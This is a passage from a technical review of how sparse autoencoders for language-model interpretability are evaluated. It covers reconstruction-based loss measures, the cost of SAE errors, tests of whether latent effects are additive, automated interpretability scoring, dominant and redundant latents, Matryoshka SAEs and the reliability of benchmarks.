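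The score makes the SAE look better than it is because deleting the activations damages the model so badly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, so the model with deleted activations, at 13, does worse than one that has learned nothing. An SAE that reduced the loss only to 7.5, a poor result, would still score 50%. If the baseline were a crude model with a loss of 7, the SAE in the example would score 80% instead of 91%.

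*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that good SAEs generally score 80–99%, but that a model run on reconstructions scoring 80% performs only as well as a much smaller one. The study ran GPT-2 small on reconstructions, one layer at a time, using SAEs trained on 128-token texts. The SAEs worked fairly well up to that length, so an average over short texts would not have revealed the problem with longer ones. On those, the reconstruction error rose sharply and the model's predictions got worse, especially when an early layer was replaced.

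The study also used Lambada, which tests whether a model can supply the missing last word of a passage. The unmodified model answered 26.6% of 1,000 questions correctly. Replacing an early layer's activations with reconstructions lowered accuracy slightly, and replacing a late layer's lowered it noticeably more. Replacing layer 10 or layer 11 gave about the same average loss on these questions, but accuracy was lower with layer 11. Average loss is therefore an incomplete measure of what the model can still do, even when reported without the scale that makes reconstructions look better.

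### Equivalent pretraining compute

Researchers can express lost performance more informatively as an equivalent reduction in training compute. A language model's loss falls fairly predictably as training compute increases, so they can fit a curve to models of different sizes and read off the compute that would give the same loss as the model running on reconstructed activations.

For illustration, suppose that each doubling of training compute lowers the loss by 5%. Going from a loss of 3 to a loss of 2 would take about 7.9 doublings, or 240 times as much compute. With the SAE that recovered 91% of the loss, the model would have the same loss as one trained with 0.4% of the compute.

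Gao and colleagues reported this measure for GPT-4 in 2024. With their SAE of 16 million latents in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. This was one of the best results of its time, and it involved replacing activations at only one layer. Replacing them at several layers can do more damage, because later SAEs receive activations that earlier ones have already distorted. In the GPT-2 experiments, replacing activations at an early layer tended to increase the reconstruction error of later SAEs.

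The 10% is a comparison of training compute, not the share of GPT-4's features that the SAE found. The last 90% of a model's training compute reduces loss by a fairly small amount, so losing a modest amount of information can raise the loss to that of a model trained with far less compute. The damaged model may also fail at different things from a model with less training. Converting loss into compute requires a good scaling curve, which researchers outside the company that trained the model often don't have.

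### SAE errors and random errors

These measures show how much harm an SAE's error does, but not whether that is a lot for an error of its size. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. For each activation, he chose a random point at the same distance from it as the SAE's reconstruction. Substituting the reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as substituting the random point, depending on the layer.

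Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for why SAE reconstructions did more harm than random points. Shrinkage wasn't the cause, because the gap remained after he corrected for the length of the reconstructions. Errors building up over many tokens didn't explain it either, because the reconstructions still did more than twice as much harm when he replaced the activation at only one token. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as random points, but others were much worse.

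The random points may have been too harmless. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and the model may ignore many of the directions in which they hardly vary. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. Suppose the model responded equally to 256 of them and ignored the rest. An error spread evenly over all 768 would have a third of its squared length in those 256. An error of the same size confined to the 256 would increase KL divergence about three times as much, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change.

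Heimersheim and Mendel had tried a more realistic comparison, which moves the activation x toward another real activation. But as Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, point out, the direction from x to another activation contains −x, so this partly deletes the original activation. They used the difference between two unrelated activations instead:

x + ε(x₁ − x₂)/‖x₁ − x₂‖

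where ε is the length of the SAE's error. They first confirmed Gurnee's result with evenly spread random errors. With the new comparison, the harm was generally close to that of the SAE, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones worked about as well as real ones. This suggests that most of Gurnee's gap came from the directions in which activations vary, and that SAEs don't make some peculiarly harmful kind of mistake.

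The reply weakens the case for calling these errors "pathological", as Gurnee did, but the damage to the model is the same whichever comparison one chooses. An SAE error does about as much harm as an equally long step along the difference between two unrelated activations. One might hope for less harm, because the SAE has access to the activation it is trying to reproduce, so its errors could fall mostly on things that matter less. A model that tolerates random noise of a certain size may still not tolerate an SAE error of that size. Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why the match between SAE errors and these steps varied considerably between layers, and both sets of experiments used GPT-2 small.

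Real and reconstructed activations also differ in how the model's output responds when researchers gradually change them. Starting from a real activation, the output barely changes at first and then changes faster, so each real activation sits on a kind of plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by adding up latents and found that they lacked these plateaus. Choosing the latents according to their statistics and geometry made the artificial activations more realistic, but the plateaus were still missing. The latents may be fine and the combinations wrong, since a real activation contains features that belong together, at the right strengths. Either way, combining plausible latents isn't enough to make an activation that affects the model's output the way a real one does.

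### Training on the model's output

An SAE can be trained directly on how its reconstruction affects the model's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the squared error in the SAE's loss with the KL divergence between the model's ordinary output and its output when it runs on the reconstruction. They kept the sparsity penalty and left the language model fixed. In a second version, they added the squared error at all later layers, so that the model would also have to reach its output in a way similar to its ordinary run.

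They compared three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small with similar effects on the model's loss, which is normally 3.14:

| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needs more than twice as many active latents as the one that matches only the output, so many of its latents seem to reconstruct parts of the activation that have little influence on the prediction. Braun and colleagues identified one such direction, which the ordinary SAE reproduced faithfully and the SAE in the last row did not. A researcher who found latents along that direction could easily mistake them for an important part of the model's computation.

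However, matching the output doesn't guarantee that the latents match the model's features. The SAE in the second row led to final predictions about as good as the ordinary SAE's, but it moved the activations at later layers much further from their normal values. The model may have reached those predictions through different computations. Adding the later layers to the objective brought their activations about as close to normal as they were with the ordinary SAE.

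Lee and Heimersheim then tested the directions one at a time by pushing an activation along each and measuring the effect on the output. The SAE trained to match only the output had the least influential directions of the three types, though its directions should have been unusually influential if end-to-end training finds the ones that matter most. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that its directions are spread more evenly over the activation space, including parts that have little effect on the output, and they caution that comparing the types at a similar L0 may be unfair. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that a low KL divergence identifies the right individual directions.

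### A small component with a large effect

The opposite case, in which a small part of the activation has a large effect, is more worrying for SAEs, because a part with little variance can be lost in the reconstruction error almost unnoticed. Anthropic's 2026 report *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The report measured variance and effect separately, though it didn't test SAE errors.

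The report introduces the Jacobian lens, which assigns a direction to each token in the model's vocabulary. To find these directions, the researchers calculated how a small change to an activation would alter the final layer at that token and all later ones, then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The direction for "rugby" is the one that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to say "rugby" now or later.

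They also made a vector for each concept by recording the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a sum of 16 Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The 16 directions accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance in the median case.

In the main test, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped the concept it had chosen for another one. Swapping the small component put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from changing the Jacobian-lens directions at later layers, its effect fell to zero.

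An SAE that reconstructed the remainder perfectly but lost the small component would explain about 93% of the concept vector's variance while missing nearly everything that let the model name the concept. Its FVU on this vector would be lower than the overall FVU of most of the SAEs described so far.

The contrast between 59% and 5% is somewhat overstated because the researchers scaled the two components to the same length. At its natural size, the Jacobian-lens component is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that this component has much more effect per unit of length, but not how much of the effect each component contributes in an ordinary run. The method also selects directions for their influence on what the model says, which partly guarantees the result. The remainder may matter for other things, since the model can still parse text and write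 fluently when the researchers suppress the Jacobian-lens component.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, so the finding isn't unique to Claude. But nobody has shown that SAEs usually lose this component, and an SAE could keep it despite a large reconstruction error.

### A reconstruction that lowers the loss

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, found that a model predicted text better from reconstructions than from the original activations, though one would expect it to do at least slightly worse. Their SAE covers several layers of a model, and for each token it reconstructs only the layer that seems most important to the next prediction. They score a layer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct token's log-probability, which estimates how much deleting the activation would lower that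 log-probability.

Running Llama 3.2 1B on ScopeSAE's reconstructions, with 64 active latents, lowered the loss by 0.20 (a loss recovered of 103%). An ordinary TopK SAE with the same number of active latents raised the loss by 0.10. Yet ScopeSAE's reconstructions were less accurate. Their error was 24% of the activation's squared length (after normalization), compared with 13% for TopK. ScopeSAE also lowered the loss on the three other models tested, by between 0.12 and 1.15.

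The method uses the correct next token to choose the layer, which might give it an unfair advantage. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment using the model's own top prediction instead and got almost the same result, a reduction of 0.21.

A better explanation is that the reconstruction makes the model more confident. The loss fell by 0.44 on tokens where the model's top prediction was correct and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong, as we would expect if the reconstruction strengthened the model's existing predictions.

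The KL divergence from the original model was 495 for ScopeSAE and 109 for TopK, so the lower loss doesn't mean the reconstruction is more faithful. (These figures are probably sums over a 512-token text, or about 1 and 0.2 per token.) When Zeng and colleagues adjusted the decoder to bring the outputs closer to the original model's, the divergence fell to 98, but the loss rose to 0.07 above normal. The adjusted SAE is better for explaining what the original model does, even though its loss recovered is lower.

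The team also split the reconstruction error into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. The cosine similarity between the error and the gradient was typically about 0.01, so the part along the gradient accounted for about a ten-thousandth of the error's squared length. Adding this part back to the reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.11, while adding back the perpendicular part raised it by 0.33.

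The ScopeSAE experiment is evidence that the size of an SAE's error doesn't reliably predict its effect, which can be large or small and can improve or worsen the model's predictions. Zeng and colleagues instead conclude that ScopeSAE improves predictions by removing material that is irrelevant to them. "Irrelevant" is too strong, since material that raises the loss by 0.33 clearly affects the output. A gradient describes the effect of only very small changes, so it may not describe the effect of an SAE's error, which isn't small.

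### Whether the effects of latents add up

Replacing the whole activation with its reconstruction tests all the latents at once. Researchers who explain or steer a model usually work with a few latents and often assume that their combined effect is the sum of their separate effects. This assumption can fail even when the reconstruction is perfect, because the SAE's decoder adds the latents' contributions together but the model's later layers aren't linear.

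Suppose two latents both indicate that a sentence is in French, and either one is enough for the model to reply in French. Removing just one doesn't change the language of the reply, but removing both does. A researcher who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither affects the reply.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often this kind of thing happens. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed various subsets of them, and recorded the effect on the model's behavior. Everything else in the activation stayed in place, including the reconstruction error. They then fitted the formula

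behavior ≈ c₀ + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + c₁₆s₁₆

where sᵢ is 1 if latent i remains and 0 if it doesn't, and tested it on subsets that they hadn't used for fitting. Their main measure is the share of the variance in behavior that the formula misses. In the French example, with all four combinations equally common, the best additive formula misses a third of the variance.

The experiments tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on six tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The additive formula usually predicted the results well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual results. Adding a term for every pair of latents raised the average to 0.996.

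To test whether the additive formula fit well because of the SAE's particular directions, the team mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that spanned the same subspace and had the same sum. The formula left more variance unexplained for these mixtures than for the SAE's latents in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, it typically left 12% unexplained for the mixtures and 2% for the latents.

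This is some of the better evidence that SAE directions have a special relationship to the model's computation, because the comparison keeps the same part of the activation and changes only how the researchers divide it. But part of the difference could have a simpler explanation. If one latent matters far more than the other 15, the behavior depends almost entirely on whether that latent is present, and an additive formula can always describe the effect of a single on-off variable. Mixing spreads that latent over all 16 contributions, which makes its nonlinear effects look like interactions between them.

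The additive assumption did much worse for steering, where researchers add directions to the activation to change what the model does. Ma and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions on Llama 3.1 8B and measured the overall effect on 1,400 exam questions. The additive formula left 64% of the variance unexplained, and its rank correlation with the actual results was 0.59. Including pairs of directions in the formula reduced the unexplained variance to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.78. There is therefore little assurance that steering directions that work well individually will work well together.

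The size of the edit may be part of the reason. In the earlier tests, removing only half of each contribution made the effects more additive in eight of nine settings. Adding many directions at once can push the activation further from those the model normally produces, which makes effects measured one at a time less reliable.

A more accurate SAE doesn't seem to make the additive formula better at predicting what several latents do together. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B, the reconstruction error (FVU) on a prompt had almost no correlation with how well the formula chose the best subset of latents. Its correlations with how often the formula got the direction of a change wrong were between −0.11 and −0.01, so the formula was, if anything, slightly more reliable on prompts with a larger error. The test keeps the reconstruction error in the activations, as careful edits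 do, so a large error can't directly distort the results. Researchers can therefore reconstruct activations accurately, edit them carefully, and still be wrong about the combined effect of several latents.

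## Measurements of how many meanings a feature has

Researchers judge how many meanings a latent has by checking whether the texts that make it fire have something in common. A dictionary may have millions of latents, too many for people to check, so researchers usually use another language model to do it.

### Automated interpretability

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI developed the standard procedure in 2023, originally for neurons. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe its steps:

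1. GPT-4 reads the five excerpts in which the neuron is most active, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a description.
2. GPT-4 then reads new excerpts and, using only the description, predicts the activation on each token as a number from 0 to 10.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or higher.

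Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so many tests of SAEs only involve predicting whether a passage makes the latent fire. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark, uses this version. One model describes the latent from examples on which it fires with different strengths. A judge then uses the description to predict which passages make the latent fire, from a set that includes both passages that do and random ones. The score is the judge's accuracy.

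A latent with only one meaning can still get a low score, because the description may be poor or the judge may lack the information it needs. For example, a latent that tracks how far a token is from the start of the text has a single meaning, but a judge that sees only a short excerpt can't predict when it fires.

A high score doesn't show that the latent has only one meaning, either. Zhang and Wang point out that a description can list five unrelated triggers, and the judge will do well by checking for each. The description can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues gave the example of a latent that fires only on phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" can score well under the original procedure because it covers every firing, even though it also covers many cases where the latent doesn't fire.

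### A rare second meaning

Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A test on 100 random tokens has a 99% chance of including neither. When it includes neither, a judge who always answers "doesn't fire" gets a perfect score, regardless of the description.

Adding passages that make the latent fire solves this problem, but the second meaning can still go unnoticed. Suppose Socrates accounts for 90% of the firings and Los Angeles for 10%, and the description is "mentions of Socrates". The test has ten passages on which the latent fires and ten on which it doesn't. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten firings involves Los Angeles, and then the description scores 100%. If one does, the judge gets that passage wrong and the description still scores 95%.

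The model that writes the description may also miss Los Angeles if it reads only the strongest examples. If it sees examples of both meanings, it can write "Socrates or Los Angeles", which raises the score to 100% without making the latent less polysemantic.

Some tests use a description to predict how strongly a latent fires, with the range from zero to the latent's maximum divided into ten equal bins. If a latent usually has a value between 1 and 9 but once reached 100, all its ordinary firings fall into the lowest bin. The test then can't show whether the description explains the differences between them.

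### Patterns in random directions

People also find it easy to see meaning in a handful of strong examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before anyone had trained SAEs on large language models. They studied BERT, an early Google language model that represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. For individual coordinates of this vector, and for random directions in the same space, they collected the ten sentences with the highest values. Two annotators then looked for a shared pattern in each of these sets and in sets of randomly drawn sentences, without knowing which kind of set they were reading.

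Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets of strongest examples for BERT's coordinates, 82% of the 33 sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. A clear pattern in a coordinate's strongest examples is therefore not evidence that the coordinate is more meaningful in BERT than a random direction.

The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a set of online questions were about what particular songs mean. The top sentences from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels often described a character taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Across four datasets, the team found an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate.

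Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones farthest out in almost any direction tend to be neighbors and share a theme. Each dataset occupies its own region, so the theme depends on the dataset. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

SAE latents should be somewhat easier to check than BERT's coordinates. A coordinate has some value for every sentence, while a latent is zero on most tokens, so a researcher can sample from all the tokens where it fires. But Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random dictionaries also get good automated interpretability scores, so sampling more widely doesn't establish that a latent matches one of the model's features.

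### Dominant latents

Researchers usually score a random sample of latents and report the average. This average gives a latent that accounts for 5% of a typical token's total activation the same weight as one that accounts for 0.001%. Zhang and Wang argue that heavily used latents should count for more, because they appear most often when researchers use an SAE to explain a model.

Their argument starts from what a usable set of units would look like. They give five criteria:

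- No two latents stand for the same concept.
- Every concept has a latent.
- Each latent stands for one concept.
- No latent is permanently inactive.
- Only a few latents are active on any input.

The first four describe a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, and the fifth keeps explanations short enough to read. A dictionary with fewer latents than concepts has to leave out or merge some concepts, while in one with more, some latents must be idle or duplicate others. Zhang and Wang have no list of concepts for a language model, so they use indirect measures.

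They define the dominance of latent i on a token as its share of the total activation:

ρᵢ = |zᵢ| / (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

A latent's dominance on a token is its share of the total activation. If three latents are active with values of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. A latent's overall dominance is its average share over many tokens. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fire most often account for 7.8% of the activation on a token, and in some SAEs more than 30%.

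Dominance doesn't measure how much a latent contributes to the model's computation, though Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most. It doesn't account for the lengths of the decoder columns or how strongly later layers respond to each direction. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that a small part of an activation can have a large effect on the model's output.

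### The ranking test

To test a latent, Zhang and Wang first gave Mistral 7B, a small open model, the 20 passages on which the latent fired most strongly. They marked the token with the highest activation in each passage but left out the activation values. They then required the model to describe the latent in one sentence of at most 15 words, which makes it hard to list several unrelated triggers.

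Next, the same model ranked three new passages, one each from the latent's high, middle and low range, using only the description. The score is the share of 20 such questions in which it put all three passages in the right order. Guessing gives one in six, or about 17%.

This test can show that a description of the Socrates latent is incomplete. Suppose the description mentions only Socrates. The high passage is about Socrates, the middle one is about Los Angeles, and the low one is about neither. The judge can identify the high passage but has to guess the order of the other two. A yes-or-no test might contain no such case, and it would not score the order of two firings. For 80 artificial latents, Zhang and Wang compared each correct description with one that swapped the high and middle cases. The correct description scored higher for all 80 latents on the ranking test, for 67 on a test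 where the judge predicts binned strengths, and for at most 22 on yes-or-no tests.

The ranking test covers only latents that fired in at least 80 of the sampled passages, so it provides little information about rare latents. It also gives a lower score to a latent with one meaning if the latent's strength varies for reasons that a short description doesn't capture. For example, a latent for French might fire more strongly on unusual words, and the description "French text" wouldn't help to rank two French passages.

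Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs, mostly on models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and sampled over 28,000 latents. They sorted the latents of each SAE into four equal groups by dominance. The most dominant quarter had an average score of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The results by design are below. (Gated SAEs decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and P-anneal gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training.)

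| Design | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant | Most dominant minus the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.9 | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 64.6 | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 66.5 | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | 67.1 | 67.4 | 71.0 | 72.3 | −3.2 |
| ReLU | 60.5 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 62.1 | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | 58.0 | 56.9 | 58.0 | +1.1 |
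| Gated | 60.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 60.6 | +1.7 |

The average gap of 2.3 percentage points is small, about one extra wrong answer in every 43 questions for a dominant latent. Given the number of SAEs, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but about a third of the SAEs don't show it. The gap is larger for BatchTopK, at about one in 17. The overall error rate may matter more to someone who relies on these descriptions, because even for the less dominant latents, more than a third of the answers were wrong. Some of those errors must come from the short descriptions and the fairly weak judge.

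Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap. Zhang and Wang suggest that their training settings left too many latents active for dominance to be meaningful. The median Gated SAE had more active latents than the activation has dimensions, and the median JumpReLU SAE had about half as many, compared with 5–7% for TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Zhang and Wang also trained 105 SAEs on artificial data with 128 known concepts, where they could control the sparsity and didn't need a judge. They measured how much better each latent matched its closest concept than its second closest. Dominant latents did significantly worse on this measure in all 15 JumpReLU SAEs, which supports the explanation, but in only 3 of the 15 Gated ones, so Gated SAEs may really be different.

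Dominant latents fire often, and a latent that fires in many contexts is harder to describe in 15 words. But the gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fire equally often, and also when they asked for longer descriptions or used a stronger model as the explainer or judge. It also appeared in public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and for Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The gap is probably real, though a latent with a low score may still have a single meaning that is hard to describe. Many of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied would probably be dominant, and some of those have a fairly clear function.

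### Latents that share a direction

A latent with one meaning can still mislead if other latents have the same meaning. Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant when their decoder columns have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They compare decoder columns because a latent's column determines what it adds to the reconstruction. In the median SAE, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

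A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is far from a perfect match. The two latents in the earlier absorption example would count as redundant at this threshold because their columns have a similarity of 0.71, although one stands for "starts with S" and the other for "short". But in Gemma, the column of the "short" latent had a similarity of only 0.12 with the first-letter probe, so much of the absorption in real SAEs probably falls below the threshold. The dominant latents still had more redundant partners than other latents at stricter thresholds, up to 0.9.

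Zhang and Wang are most concerned about pairs of latents that fire in different contexts but write in nearly the same direction, which they call sharding. They give an example from a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M. Latent 41902 fires on "the", and latent 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose". In Zhang and Wang's sample, the latents fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. The cosine similarity is 0.21 between their encoder directions and 0.74 between their decoder columns.

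To compare the two latents' effects, Zhang and Wang added an equal amount of each decoder direction to the model's activations at places where neither latent was active, and measured the model's score for the next token "aim". The first direction raised the score by 0.56 on average and the second by 0.61. Across the 18 prompts, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of 0.94. Someone tracing the model's computation might treat these latents as two separate causes, or switch one off and wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents whatever they share.

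The example shows that sharding can occur, but one pair and one target token are weak evidence of how common it is. Among pairs with similar decoder columns, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. Some of these could be cases of absorption, because a fully absorbed parent latent does not fire where the child latent does.

### Wider dictionaries and Matryoshka SAEs

Automated interpretability also misses the gaps that absorption leaves in a latent. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. Wider SAEs generally had more accurate reconstructions and latents that were easier to describe. But absorption also increased with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

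All the SAEs trained on the same amount of text, but wider SAEs need more to finish training, so undertraining may explain part of the increase. The increase still fits the theory of absorption and the earlier Gemma results.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed this kind of SAE to prevent absorption. Their main version has five nested dictionaries with 2,048 to 65,536 latents. The loss adds up the squared errors of all five:

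loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Each reconstruction x̂ᵢ may use only the latents in its own dictionary, so the general latents in the smallest dictionary can't rely on specific latents outside it.

The two-feature example shows why this helps. Put the parent's latent in the small dictionary and the child's latent only in the large one. When both features are present, the activation is w1 + w2, and the small dictionary reconstructs (1 − δ)w1, where δ is the degree of absorption. Its squared error is

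‖δw1 + w2‖² = 1 + δ²

In an ordinary SAE, absorption costs nothing in reconstruction. Here, full absorption doubles the small dictionary's error on these tokens from 1 to 2.

The small dictionary is narrow, though, so it is prone to hedging. In the same example, the child appears in a quarter of the parent's occurrences and never occurs without the parent. By the earlier hedging formula, the parent column that minimizes the small dictionary's error is therefore w1 + 0.25w2. The larger dictionaries pull this column back toward w1, but the nested loss may still reduce absorption while introducing some mixing.

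On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed an average of one latent per first letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with BatchTopK's 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

The two designs had similar automated interpretability scores despite the tenfold difference in absorption. This makes sense if the test rarely includes the exceptions. A latent that fires on words starting with S, but not on "short", gets a good score for "words that start with S" if the test doesn't include "short".

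Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems with larger SAEs are not fundamental but come from shortsighted training objectives. Their conclusion is persuasive for absorption of first letters, but other results are less encouraging. Matryoshka SAEs recovered few of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, and their dominant latents did worse on the ranking test. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that the most useful features reappear at other sparsity levels.

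### How reliable the scores are

Comparisons like these depend on scores that may be noisy or measure the wrong thing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin measured the noise in six SAEBench tests by running each one five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The automated interpretability score averaged 0.839 and varied little. He estimates that two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least 0.016 on this score before the difference can be distinguished from noise. For probing with a single latent, the minimum is 0.035.

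Two of the tests try to measure whether different concepts have separate latents, which makes them especially relevant to polysemanticity:

- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender. It switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and checks whether the classifier improves.
- Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents for one class, such as one profession, and checks whether the classifier for that class suffers more than the others.

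Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both did badly in Chanin's audit. When the tests switched off 500 latents, the scores got worse as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin also applied the tests to 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known features. With ten latents switched off, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35. Targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with how closely the SAEs matched the true features. Bussmann and colleagues had used both scores as evidence that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better, but after these results the scores are weak evidence for that claim.

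Probing did better. For features that the dictionaries were wide enough to include, probing accuracy with four latents had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the match to the true features. But with 16 latents, almost every SAE scored close to the maximum, above 99%, even though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also compared four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. A small improvement reported for a new SAE design may therefore be due only to chance differences between training runs.

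The audit couldn't check whether automated interpretability measures the right thing, because the synthetic features have no text to describe. It also didn't cover the absorption score, which provides the strongest evidence for Matryoshka SAEs.

### Scores without labels or descriptions

Another approach measures how similar the examples that activate a latent are to each other, without using descriptions. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) compares two such measures on SAEs for image models.

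The older one, the MonoSemanticity Score, uses a separate model to turn each image into a vector. A latent scores well if the images that activate it have similar vectors. The score depends heavily on which separate model is used. The average cosine similarity between two images is 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. Latents got the highest scores with CLIP and the lowest with DINOv3, so the scores partly reflected how similar each model's image vectors are in general.

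Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative, the Tversky score, that uses only the SAE. For each image, they list the latents that are more active than their own average. For two images with lists A and B, the similarity is

number of latents in both lists / number of latents in either list

A latent's score is the average similarity between the images in each pair that activates it. For example, if one image activates latents for wings, beaks and feathers, and another activates those for wings, beaks and sky, they share two of four latents, so their similarity is 0.5.

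On DINOv3, the two scores mostly agreed, with rank correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings. Where they disagreed, the new score sometimes looked more sensible. For example, it gave 0.12 to a latent for islands and musical instruments, and 0.05 to one for animals, textures, boats and food. The older score gave both about 0.3 and ranked the second higher.

The Tversky score relies on the assumption that a latent with one meaning fires in similar surroundings, which is often false. A latent for "red" might fire on cars, roses and flags, which have little else in common, and would score badly. A latent that merges bread and butter could score well because the two often appear together. Co-occurrence also makes an SAE more likely to merge features, so the score may miss the mergers that training tends to produce.

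It also depends on the number of active latents. If two images each have ten active latents and share only the one under test, their similarity is 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active latents each, it is 1/127, or about 0.008. Scores for SAEs with different sparsity settings are therefore hard to compare. Filus and Pokuciński tested only models that process images, so it is unclear how well either score would work on text.

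### Merged features and features the model shares

None of these scores shows whether the SAE merged two features or the model itself treats them as one. Bussmann and colleagues illustrate the first case with an SAE that has a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

The reconstruction error can help show whether a latent with two meanings combines two of the model's directions or matches a single direction that the model uses for both. Suppose the model represents Socrates along a direction u and Los Angeles along a perpendicular direction v, both of length 1, and the SAE has one latent that points halfway between them. For an activation of u, the latent's best reconstruction is (u + v)/2, which leaves an error of (u − v)/2. For an activation of v, the error is (v − u)/2. The two meanings therefore leave opposite errors, unless other latents reconstruct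 what this one misses. If the model used a single direction for both, the latent could reconstruct either case exactly, and this pattern would not appear.

Different words tend to follow Socrates and Los Angeles, so the model certainly distinguishes them somewhere, and a researcher will nearly always find some difference between the two groups of real activations. That difference matters to the latent's meaning only if the model uses it for whatever the latent is supposed to explain.

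An intervention could provide better evidence. A researcher could estimate one direction from the Socrates cases and another from the Los Angeles cases, then change the activation along each separately. If the two changes affect the relevant behavior differently, the model has two separate features that the SAE has merged. If the effects are the same in both contexts, the model may be using one feature that people would describe as two. Zhang and Wang's experiment with "the" and the possessives made a similar comparison, but started with two latents and found that they had much the same effect.

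If the SAE merged two of the model's features into one latent, a better SAE should give each feature its own latent. If the model has only one feature, splitting the latent into "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" would make both halves easier to describe and raise the automated interpretability score, but the dictionary would describe the model less accurately.

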